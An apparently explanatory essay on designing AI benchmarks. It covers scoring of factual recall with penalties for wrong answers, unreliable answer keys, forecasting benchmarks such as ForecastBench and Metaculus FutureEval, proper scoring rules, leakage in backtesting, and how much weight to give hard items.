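When Jackson and colleagues published the first results in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but scored below zero because it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36%, but it guessed less and came first with a score of 4.8. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a milder penalty of 0.5 would reduce this problem, although no model they tested declined more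 than 58% of the questions.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Claude Fable 5 reached 40 in June, seven points above the previous leader, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, and the current version has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows that Claude Fable 5.2 still scores 67, the highest of any model, with an accuracy of 79%. The gap between those figures means it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, so even the best model on this test guesses wrongly more often than it declines to answer.

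The single score can hide opposite changes. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, against 65.4% for Fable 5, but it also gave wrong answers to a larger share of the rest, 72.6% against 63.6%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the two effects cancelled out. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, both as percentages of all questions, gives about 43.4 for each model.

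The rate of wrong answers is no better as a measure by itself. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4% of the questions they didn't get right, but the next lowest, at 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Artificial Analysis therefore counts the two abilities separately in its overall index of model intelligence. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on these questions makes up 10% of the index and avoiding wrong answers another 5%.

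### What changes when the model can search

All these scores come from models without search. When Haas and colleagues turned tools on, performance on SimpleQA Verified became nearly perfect. The same questions then tested whether a model could look up a fact, which nearly every leading model can. On *ListQA*, giving models the right documents raised scores by 34 to 65 points.

A designer who allows search needs questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to confirm, like those in BrowseComp. One way to write such a question is to start with the answer. The writer might pick an obscure footballer and list facts about him, such as the decade of his only international match, his father's profession and the kind of shop he opened after retiring. Thousands of players fit each clue, but very few fit them all. Someone who knows the name can check the clues in minutes, while a model given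 only the clues must find and eliminate candidates.

Success on such an item depends more on planning and persistence than on memory. The item may also have more than one correct answer, because the writer knows that the chosen footballer fits but hasn't checked all the others. The protection lasts only while the answer stays off the web, and some of BrowseComp's answers have since leaked there.

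A battery can include both kinds of question if it keeps them separate. The evaluator would turn search off for short questions like SimpleQA's, to measure recall and willingness to decline, and turn it on for questions like BrowseComp's.

### When the recorded answer is wrong

The main objection to factual questions is that the evaluator has to trust the record. No program can confirm that a reference work gives the right date in the way Lean can confirm that a proof is valid. Sources also disappear. Haas and colleagues found that some of SimpleQA's reference links no longer worked or led to irrelevant pages. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Reviewers have found errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, as well. A wrong answer key can give credit to a model that repeats the mistake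 and mark a correct answer wrong.

Having experts write the key doesn't solve this. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check sentences from AI-written research reports. Each specialist proposed questions in a field where they had published, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the sentences were hidden tests with known answers. Huang and colleagues had planted an error, such as a reversed cause and effect, in about four in five of these. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden tests correctly, even though full payment depended on passing them. Since only about one in five had no planted error, at least half of the specialists' mistakes must have been planted errors they missed.

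Huang and colleagues conclude that a key should stay open to revision, and propose a procedure that they call Audit-then-Score:

1. The model under test judges every claim. Where it disagrees with the key, it submits its evidence.
2. An auditor, either an expert or a trusted model, compares this evidence with the reasoning recorded in the key and accepts whichever is stronger.
3. The evaluator updates the key and only then scores the model.

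They repeated this three times with the same specialists and progressively stronger models. Accuracy on the hidden tests rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then to 85.3% and 90.9%. In the first round, the specialists corrected their own mistakes on 22.4% of the hidden tests after seeing a correct verdict from the model, while a wrong verdict misled them on only 2.8%. No specialist found the right answer on the 11.2% where specialist and model had both started out wrong, so a second look doesn't seem to have been enough without a correct verdict from the model. The procedure can therefore correct specialists' mistakes only on tests that some model already gets right.

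The work took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims. On the test portion, the experts spent about two-thirds of their time on the initial labeling and the rest on the three audits. The key might also come to reflect the tendencies of the models that propose changes, so Huang and colleagues plan a new expert review whenever revisions change more than 5% of it. They tie every published score to a version of the key, because a model's score can change when the key does.

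The 60.8% figure shouldn't be applied to simpler questions. Checking one sentence in a research report can take hours and require reading several papers, whereas the third annotator in SimpleQA matched the key 94.4% of the time. For short questions, the greater risk is that selecting the ones models get wrong also selects those with faulty keys. An evaluator who selects questions this way should recheck the sources afterwards, as Haas and colleagues did before discarding 145 of their 1,218 questions.

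## The case for forecasting questions

A recorded answer can leak, and it can be wrong from the start. An open question about the future avoids both problems because its answer doesn't exist yet. Supporters of forecasting questions therefore see future events as the only answer key that nobody can leak. A forecasting question also has a known date by which its answer will arrive, whereas an unsolved mathematics problem might stay open for decades.

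Forecasts also test how well a model weighs incomplete evidence. To judge whether US unemployment will be above 4.5% in March 2027, a model has to consider both recent hiring figures and how often the rate moves that far in a few months. The main drawback is that the evaluator has to wait for a score.

### Writing a question that events will settle

The writer has to specify a date, a source that will settle the question, and a rule for anything that might go wrong. The unemployment item names the month, the publisher and the version of the figure. The word "above" means a rate of exactly 4.5% counts as No. But the item has no rule for a missing figure. A government shutdown could stop the survey, so a careful writer would add that the question is void if the Bureau has not published the figure by the end of June 2027.

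Experienced question writers also need a rule for annulling questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI systems. It settled another question, on the average US price of regular gasoline in April, at $4.103 using the Energy Information Administration's figures.

Forecasting questions are sometimes settled incorrectly. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note that the prediction market Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions mistakenly or controversially. They also cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for an AI search tool that settled automatically generated questions. These mistakes change which forecast scores best. If the evaluator records 2% of outcomes wrongly, a forecaster who is certain of an event should say 98%.

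### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

The Brier score on one question is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The evaluator averages this over all the questions. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

If the true chance of an event is p, the expected score of a forecast f is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

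The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is the penalty for misstating the probability, which is zero only when f equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *strictly proper*. Plain accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, lacks this property because it scores forecasts of 51% and 99% the same.

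Suppose the true chance is 0.8. One forecaster says 0.8 and another exaggerates to 0.95.

| | Forecast of 0.8 | Forecast of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the event happens | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Score if it doesn't | 0.64 | 0.9025 |
| Expected score | 0.16 | 0.1825 |

The honest forecaster scores better by 0.0225 on average. But the exaggerator has an 80% chance of scoring better on any single question, and a 38% chance of being ahead over ten questions.

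The number of questions needed to tell them apart depends on how much the difference between their scores varies. The exaggerator scores 0.0375 better when the event happens and 0.2625 worse when it doesn't. These values are 0.3 apart, so the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.12/√n. The expected gap of 0.0225 equals two standard errors when

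n = (2 × 0.12 / 0.0225)² ≈ 114.

Even then, the measured gap would fall short of two standard errors about half the time by chance. The benchmark would need about 230 questions for the gap to reach two standard errors four times out of five.

Forecasting questions must be independent, but real ones often aren't. Paleka and colleagues imagine a model that in September 2024 forecast dozens of political and economic events for 2025, many of which depended on who won the presidential election. A model should average over both results. One that treated a single result as certain would do badly if it was wrong, but if it was right it could beat every model that averaged. In a table of many models, the top one may have got there this way. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods so that no single event dominates.

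They also warn against relying on *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Suppose 100 cardinals are eligible to become pope. Giving each 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred wins, but it is useless. A better-informed forecaster might give five favorites 10% each and the others 0.5%. If one of the favorites wins, this forecaster looks badly calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true. But they get a better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 (lower is better).

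### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses two kinds of question. *Market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people are already forecasting the same events. *Dataset questions* are generated by a program that fills in templates using regularly updated data. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date.

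In the original design, Karger and colleagues drew a new set of 1,000 questions every two weeks from a bank of about 6,400. Half of the bank came from one database of conflicts and protests, so they took equal numbers from each of nine sources and spread them across topics. Each dataset question had eight deadlines, from seven days to ten years away. Half of the set was pairs of questions, such as whether the stock market will reach a record high and whether the US will enter a recession. The model had to give a probability for each combination of outcomes, which tests whether its forecasts reflect how events are connected.

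Developers had 24 hours to return their forecasts, too little time for people to answer 1,000 questions by hand. A skipped dataset question was counted as a forecast of 50%, so models gained no advantage by skipping the difficult ones. A skipped market question was counted as the crowd's forecast, because otherwise a developer could have gained by copying that forecast from the website.

Copying is still the main weakness of market questions. Although the outcome can't leak, a model can copy other people's forecasts, which are often good. ForecastBench also scored unsettled market questions against the crowd's latest forecast, which made copying even more effective. Paleka and colleagues propose giving every model the market price and measuring how much its forecast improves on that price.

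Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, ran a test of this kind in August. Of the ForecastBench entrants with enough settled market questions, 442 had scored worse than the market price they were given. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, Dominus found that no entrant had clearly beaten the price. The closest were a system from the company Cassi AI and the median forecast of the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

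*AIA Forecaster* objects to the subjects of some questions, such as chess players' ratings in ForecastBench and podcast rankings in the Metaculus series. Skill at forecasting these might be a poor predictor of skill at forecasting a war or a recession. Equal sampling stops one source from dominating, but it doesn't make the questions from that source more important.

### Metaculus FutureEval

FutureEval, the Metaculus series, hides the human forecasts from the AI systems, or bots. In spring 2026, a new question opened to the bots every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, had three days to answer about a third of the same questions in a private tournament. The bots answered those questions in the last 90 minutes of the three days.

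Metaculus compares the median forecast of the professionals with that of the ten best bots. It picks those bots by their results on the other questions, so luck on the shared ones can't earn a bot its place. For an event that happens, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

If the bots forecast 60%, the professionals forecast 80%, and the event happens, the bots score −28.8. This score comes from a logarithmic rule, which is strictly proper like the Brier score but penalizes confident mistakes more severely. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens loses an unlimited number of points.

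### Have models caught up with the best human forecasters?

In 2024 they clearly hadn't. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters' median scored 0.096, against 0.121 for the median of 500 members of the public. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 even with access to the crowd's forecasts on market questions, and 0.136 without them. About a year later, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, and the public median had fallen to 22nd place, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (These later scores adjust for the difficulty of the questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the first ones.)

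In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the Forecasting Research Institute then extrapolated the trend and expected models to match superforecasters in November 2026. In July, ahead of that date, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Earlier in the year, superforecasters had led the nearest AI on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on a 100-point scale, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

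Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters answered their questions once, in 2024, and that the models have been improving since. The two groups have no questions in common, so the result depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. The comparison that Karger and colleagues published also included superforecasters' predictions on only 76 market questions. If scores varied as much as in the worked example, 76 questions would give a standard error of 0.014, too large to detect a gap of 0.0225 reliably.

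FutureEval avoids these problems because people and bots answer the same questions at nearly the same time, and its results support the same conclusion. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question, which means the professionals gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability in relative terms. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points that summer, or about 0.3% more probability (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, December 1, 2026). The summer gap is well within chance (p = 0.94). However, the best individual forecasters are still human. Professionals took the top four places in a combined ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

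Bots also do well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and AI systems. On August 20, they held five of the top ten places, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

Together these results are strong evidence that the best AI systems now match top human forecasters on questions of this kind, but they don't yet show that the systems surpass them. Most of these systems add search and other software to one or more models, so their scores don't isolate the model's own ability. To compare models, Metaculus runs its own bots with the same prompt and changes only the model or the search service. The best of these bots came 18th of 173 in spring.

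In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks the next step is to find out how far this success extends to less traditional questions. One example is a conditional question, such as how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. This is harder to score because if the Democrats lose, nobody learns what would have happened if they had won.

### Questions that have already been settled

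A designer who doesn't want to wait can ask the model to forecast past events as if it were still, say, January 2025. This method, called *backtesting*, gives a score at once, and the designer can repeat it for every new model. But the answers already exist, and Paleka and colleagues describe three ways they reach the model.

The date of a backtest can reveal the answer to a forecasting question. For example, a model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out that the answer to the 2021 question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" is No, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could have confirmed a Yes before then. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset had been settled early in a similar way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for this reason. Evaluators can avoid this problem by keeping only questions for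 which they could have confirmed any possible outcome by the test date.

Questions that a model writes from old news articles have a related flaw. News reports mostly cover things that happened, often in detail that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

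Back-dated search can also leak answers. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September of that year. They found a page dated January that mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. Websites update pages without changing the date, and sidebars show current news. Correct dates don't fully solve the problem, because today's search engine ranks old pages in ways that reflect later events. When they searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages about the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. A frozen archive with reliable dates keeps later text out of the pages, but keeping later events from affecting the ranking also requires a simple or old ranking method.

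The third route is training on data from after the stated cutoff. Developers publish a cutoff date to tell users when a model's knowledge may be out of date, but they don't guarantee that its training data contains nothing later. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and responded that it had no information about a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi. When Paleka and colleagues told it that the cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. They concede that the answer may have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed the visit. A buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff reduces the risk. Using only events after the model's release is safer, as long as the developer hasn't since added news to the instructions the model receives.

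Forecasting questions avoid all three problems, and the wait for results can be short. ForecastBench publishes preliminary results once 225 of an entrant's dataset questions have been settled, typically after about ten days, and adds systems to its main table after 50 days. But scores this early cover only near-term events, and the ten-year questions from 2024 will remain open until 2034.

### Choosing hard forecasts before the outcome

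Every model may get a forecast wrong simply because something unlikely happened, whereas a mathematics item that every model gets wrong is probably hard or faulty. A designer who collects the forecasts that models "failed" will therefore collect unlikely outcomes, and the resulting test will reward models that exaggerate the chance of such outcomes.

Suppose 100 events each have a 10% chance of happening, and about ten do. An honest forecaster says 10% every time, and an alarmist says 60%.

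| Questions scored | Honest (10%) | Alarmist (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Only the ten events that happened | 0.81 | 0.16 |

The alarmist scores far worse overall but easily wins on the surprises. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) takes its name from this problem. The public often checks forecasts only after a disaster, which rewards forecasters who always predict one. Judging forecasts this way is misleading even if nobody exaggerates. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday and checks whether its forecast predicted this. If the shop looks only at days of extreme demand, even a well-calibrated forecast will appear to have been too low.

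Extra weight for surprising outcomes causes the same trouble as selection. If an evaluator multiplies the Brier score by w whenever an unlikely event happens, the forecast with the best expected score is no longer p but

wp / (wp + 1 − p).

For a 10% event with a weight of 9, the best answer is 50%.

The evaluator can safely choose or weight questions by anything fixed before the outcome, such as the time until the deadline or how close a market price is to 50%. The weight is then the same whether or not the event happens, so forecasters still score best by reporting the probability they believe. How much weight to give hard questions is a separate decision.

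The ordinary average already gives some questions more influence than others. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance, scored so that lower is better. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the even-odds questions scores 0.125. Another forecaster has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions. This forecaster scores about 0.10 and ranks higher. An evaluator who cares about rare events should report scores on them separately.

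### SocietyBench: disguising the past

In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) try to make backtesting safe by hiding which event the questions are about. They built timelines of five real events, including the TikTok ban and Donald Trump's tariffs, from news and social media. They replaced every name and shifted all the dates in a timeline by the same amount, up to 180 days. Three language models tried to identify the original event, and the disguise had to be improved if they succeeded. The model under test reads the timeline up to a chosen day and forecasts what comes next. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models tested, with 75.0 out of 100. Uninformed guessing scores about 50.

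When the real names and dates were put back, the scores for probabilities rose by only one point on average. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that memory doesn't help much. But the small rise could also mean that the disguise fails, since a model that already recognizes the event gains little from being told its name. The bank's more than 25,000 probability questions in each language concern only five events, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. GPT-5.5 still ranked first whichever event was left out.

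The most useful results for a designer come from rescoring the same answers after changing the benchmark. SocietyBench gives less weight to questions about the distant future and to those that cover only a few days, but these weights made little difference. Both weights depend only on dates, so they don't reward exaggeration. The table compares GPT-5.5 with ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro under several scoring rules.

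| Scoring rule | GPT-5.5 | Doubao | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: weighted absolute error | 75.3 | 64.3 | 11.0 |
| Equal weights | 74.2 | 64.2 | 10.0 |
| Much lower weight for distant events | 75.0 | 63.1 | 11.9 |
| Brier score, rescaled | 70.8 | 57.4 | 13.4 |
| Logarithmic score, rescaled | 65.0 | 45.4 | 19.6 |

The original rule has a flaw that the new weights don't fix. It scores a forecast by its unsquared distance from the outcome, so it is not a proper score. In the worked example, the honest forecast of 0.8 would earn 68 points on average, the exaggerated 0.95 would earn 77, and a forecast of 1 would earn 80. The models ranked in the same order under the Brier and logarithmic scores, but a developer who trained a model to do well on the original rule would teach it to exaggerate.

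ForecastBench's newer 100-point scale, the Brier Index, has a milder version of this issue. The Forecasting Research Institute introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because few people can tell whether a Brier score of 0.103 is good. After a reader objected, the institute conceded that the index isn't guaranteed to be strictly proper, though it says the ranking is unaffected.

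The mix of questions affected scores more than the weights did. Nearly half of SocietyBench's probability questions ask whether an event will happen within periods that grow from 7 to 90 days. Removing these questions raised the six models' average score by 7.2 points, because models tend to predict that whatever is in the news will continue. Removing the questions about invented events, which models reject easily, lowered the average by 3.4 points. Removing either of the other two types changed the average by less than a point.

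The balance of true and false answers can change the ranking. The models averaged 76.1 on events that didn't happen and 60.3 on events that did. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3 and 46.4, while Doubao scored 71.6 and 59.8. The two would be almost level on an even mix, but Claude would lead by about four points on the mix in the spring FutureEval tournament, where 67% of yes-or-no questions ended in No. Wang and colleagues keep their question bank close to even so that a tendency to answer No isn't mistaken for skill.

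## How much weight the hardest items should carry

A designer can reasonably give more weight to a mathematics, code or factual item that strong models keep failing, provided its answer key is correct, because those failures show that the item is hard. Forecasts shouldn't get extra weight just because models got them wrong. A plain average is also a choice of weights, because it weights each level of difficulty by its share of the items.

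Designers take three positions on how much weight the hardest items should carry. Some would give them most of the weight, because the leading models all solve the easy items. Others would spread the weight evenly across difficulty levels, so that the score favors none of them. A third group would match the weights to real use, so if 5% of the requests people make are hard, hard items would get 5% of the weight.

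### How a benchmark saturates

The argument for the hardest items starts with saturation, when the top models score so close to a benchmark's maximum that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, went from almost unsolved to saturated in 14 months. The problem writers, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent weeks on a small research project and turned the result into one problem with an answer that a program can check.

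| Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Revised |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Revised |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Revised |

The 13% comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and the 38% from its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The other scores come from a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch corrected or removed 19 faulty problems in the revision, which may explain part of the jump from 38% to 83%.

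The revised set has 43 problems, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of the 41 private problems, so a better model could beat it by only one. Astra had also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the set saturated.

The benchmark was not very informative at the bottom of its range either. GPT-5 Pro's record of 13% put it one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a gap Epoch AI described as not statistically significant. FrontierMath Erdős now has the same weakness, because four of the five models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested solved none of its 68 conjectures. A model able to solve 4% of such problems would have about a 6% chance of solving none of the 68, so the four models that scored zero could differ in ability.

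Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, build an economic model around this pattern. They assume that an item separates models best when its difficulty matches the ability of the leading models, and less well the further it is from that level. As models improve, the useful items are increasingly ones that used to be too hard. They also assume that the cost of writing an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because few experts can write the hardest ones. If they are right, a benchmark becomes more expensive to maintain as its older items stop being useful.

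Their model supports giving hard items more weight only if some of the AI systems being tested can solve them, because an item that every system fails separates them no better than one that every system passes.

### Which items tell models apart

Item response theory makes this precise. It began in educational testing as a way to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions from the same table of results. The simplest version gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and assumes that

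Pr(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 95% if three units higher. A program fits the formula to the table by finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

The table below applies the formula to two models with abilities of 2 and 2.5. The last column shows how many items of each difficulty a test would need for the expected gap between the models to equal two standard errors.

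| Item difficulty | Model with ability 2 | Model with ability 2.5 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 95.3% | 97.1% | about 900 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 62.2% | about 130 |
| 5 | 4.7% | 7.6% | about 570 |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.4% | about 10,000 |

The items that separate these models best are the ones they solve about half the time. To see why, let p be a model's chance of solving an item. If its ability rises by a small amount δ, p rises by about p(1 − p)δ. A single result, scored 1 or 0, has a variance of p(1 − p). Statisticians measure the information in a result by squaring the rate at which p changes and dividing by the variance, which gives

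[p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p).

The quantity p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. It falls to about 0.048 when p is 5% or 95%, and almost to zero for an item that no model solves. Such an item shows only that every model's ability is well below the item's difficulty. The results can't establish how difficult the item is, because a higher difficulty estimate always fits a set of failures slightly better.

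Although item response theory estimates difficulty, its one-parameter version gives no extra credit for solving hard items. Write y = 1 for a correct answer and y = 0 for a wrong one. The logarithm of the probability of a model's results is then the sum, over all items, of

y(θ − b) − ln(1 + e^(θ − b)).

The answers affect the estimate of θ only through the sum of yθ, which is θ times the number of correct answers. Two models that each solve 60 of the same 100 items therefore get the same ability estimate, even if one solved far more of the hard items. When all models take the same test, the method ranks them in the same order as accuracy.

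A two-parameter version of item response theory adds a number for how sharply success on an item rises with ability, and gives more weight to items where the rise is sharp. A hard item gains weight only if stronger models solve it much more reliably than weaker ones. The theory is therefore more useful for choosing items, and for comparing models that took different ones, than for justifying giving hard items extra weight.

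The formula also assumes that one ability explains a model's results on every item. That may be roughly true for a set of competition problems, but it is doubtful for a benchmark that mixes the francium question with proofs and forecasts.

### Extra weight or extra items?

A designer may still want to reward success on hard items, simply because that is the ability of interest. The cost of doing so depends on how many hard items there are. Consider a battery of 60 easy, 30 medium and 10 hard items, and two models with these long-run success rates:

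| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 70% | 10% |
| Model B | 94% | 66% | 40% |

B is far better than A on hard items and slightly worse on the rest. With a plain average, A's expected score is 79.0 and B's is 80.2, so B leads by only 1.2 points.

The standard error of that lead depends on how much the results vary. On a single item, the difference between the two models' results has the variance

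v = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B),

which is 0.104 for easy items, 0.434 for medium ones and 0.330 for hard ones. If each level of difficulty has weight w and n items, the standard error of the lead is the square root of the sum of w²v/n over the three levels. The plain average has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which give an error of 4.8 points. B's lead is only a quarter of that.

Now change the weights to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. B's expected lead becomes

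0.2 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−4) + 0.5 × 30 = 13.6 points,

but the standard error doubles to 9.8. Half of the score now rests on ten items. Each hard item is worth 5 points and each easy one a third of a point. In a typical run, B solves four of the hard items and A solves one. If each happened to solve two, A would lead by 1.4 points.

| Items (easy / medium / hard) | Weights | B's lead | Standard error | Lead ÷ error |
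|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | Plain average | 1.2 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.5 | 13.6 | 9.8 | 1.4 |
| 60 / 30 / 90 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.5 | 13.6 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 60 / 30 / 90 | Plain average | 14.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

With 90 hard items and the same weights, the error returns to 4.8 points. B's lead would then exceed two standard errors about four times out of five, up from about one in four with ten hard items. The last row shows that the weights are no longer needed. Half of the 180 items are now hard, so a plain average gives them half the weight, with a smaller error.

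The weights revealed a real difference in this example only because B was much better on hard items, which an evaluator doesn't know in advance. Giving hard items more weight without adding more of them mostly adds noise. If both models could solve 25% of the hard items, the standard error of the weighted gap would be 10.4 points, compared with 4.8 for the plain average, so a ten-point gap could easily appear by chance.

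These errors are calculated as if the two models succeed and fail independently. In practice they often solve the same items, which makes the comparison more precise. But even if A and B overlapped as much as their success rates allow, the error with ten hard items would still be 7.3 points. Running each item several times also reduces the error, but it can't correct for luck in which ten hard items the designer wrote.

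A designer who can afford only 100 items can replace some of the easy ones with harder ones. If easy, medium and hard items carry weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a battery of 12 easy, 36 medium and 52 hard items has an error of 5.5 points. This replacement may cost more than it appears to if Esposito and Zhang are right about the price of hard items.

### What difficulty weights do to real rankings

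Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, developed a method that gives more credit for hard questions, and applied it to 30 models and 35,550 questions from six benchmarks. The method divides each question's difficulty score equally among the models that solved it, and each model's score equally among the questions it failed. It repeats these two steps until the scores settle. A question scores high if strong models failed it, and a model scores high if it solved such questions. Questions that every model solved or every model failed have to be dropped first, which removed about 2% of the questions.

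The resulting ranking was close to the one by accuracy, with a Kendall's τ of 0.85. This statistic is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in the opposite order. Thirty models make 435 pairs, so 0.85 means that the order differed for about 33 pairs.

One of those changes is hard to defend. Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, ranked above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite even though its accuracy was 20.2% and DeepSeek's was 30.5%. Zhang and colleagues explain that Qwen answered 5.5% of the hard questions correctly and DeepSeek only 2.4%. However, nearly two-thirds of the questions come from multiple-choice benchmarks, where a weak model can guess some hard answers correctly and get extra credit for them.

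Zhang and colleagues found that their difficulty scores matched the consensus of human raters 90% of the time, compared with 50% to 53% for three versions of item response theory. This is good evidence that the method identifies questions people consider hard, but it doesn't show how much credit a model should get for solving them.

A wider comparison found that most other ranking methods order models almost the same way as plain accuracy. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models 80 times on every question from four 30-question mathematics contests. They ranked the models by 72 methods, including item response theory, chess-style ratings and voting rules. The other methods' average agreement with plain accuracy was between 0.93 and 0.95, depending on the contest, and at least 19 of them reproduced its order exactly every time.

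The largest disagreements came from a few voting rules and the methods that weight questions by difficulty. The lowest agreement on each contest was between 0.68 and 0.79. Hariri and colleagues took accuracy as their standard, so a disagreement doesn't prove a mistake, but it does show that weighting by difficulty is one of the few choices that can noticeably change a ranking.

Chance can change the ranking nearly as much as the choice of formula can. When Hariri and colleagues used only one of the 80 attempts at each question, even the best method's agreement with the ranking by accuracy over all 80 was between 0.78 and 0.86, which means it put 13 to 21 of the 190 pairs of models in the wrong order. An evaluator with 30 questions may gain more from repeated runs than from a cleverer formula.

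Difficulty weights don't always add noise. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, reports that its weights reduced the average spread between ten runs of the same model from 2.57% to 2.45%. It attributes the improvement to a correction for how well known the subjects of the questions are. If one run draws more famous subjects than another, the weights can offset some of the advantage. Both the reduction in spread and the change in average accuracy (0.05 points) were tiny. These weights were also much milder than a scheme that gives half of the score to ten items.

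### Spreading items evenly over difficulty

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for an even spread and treats a benchmark as a distribution.

Each item has a difficulty z from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), and a plain average gives every item the same weight. The designer also chooses a target, the distribution of difficulty that the score should reflect. If the benchmark's distribution of difficulty differs from the target, the gap between two models' average scores on the benchmark may differ from the gap under the target.

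Sun and colleagues prove a limit on this distortion:

|gap on the benchmark − gap under the target| ≤ L × W.

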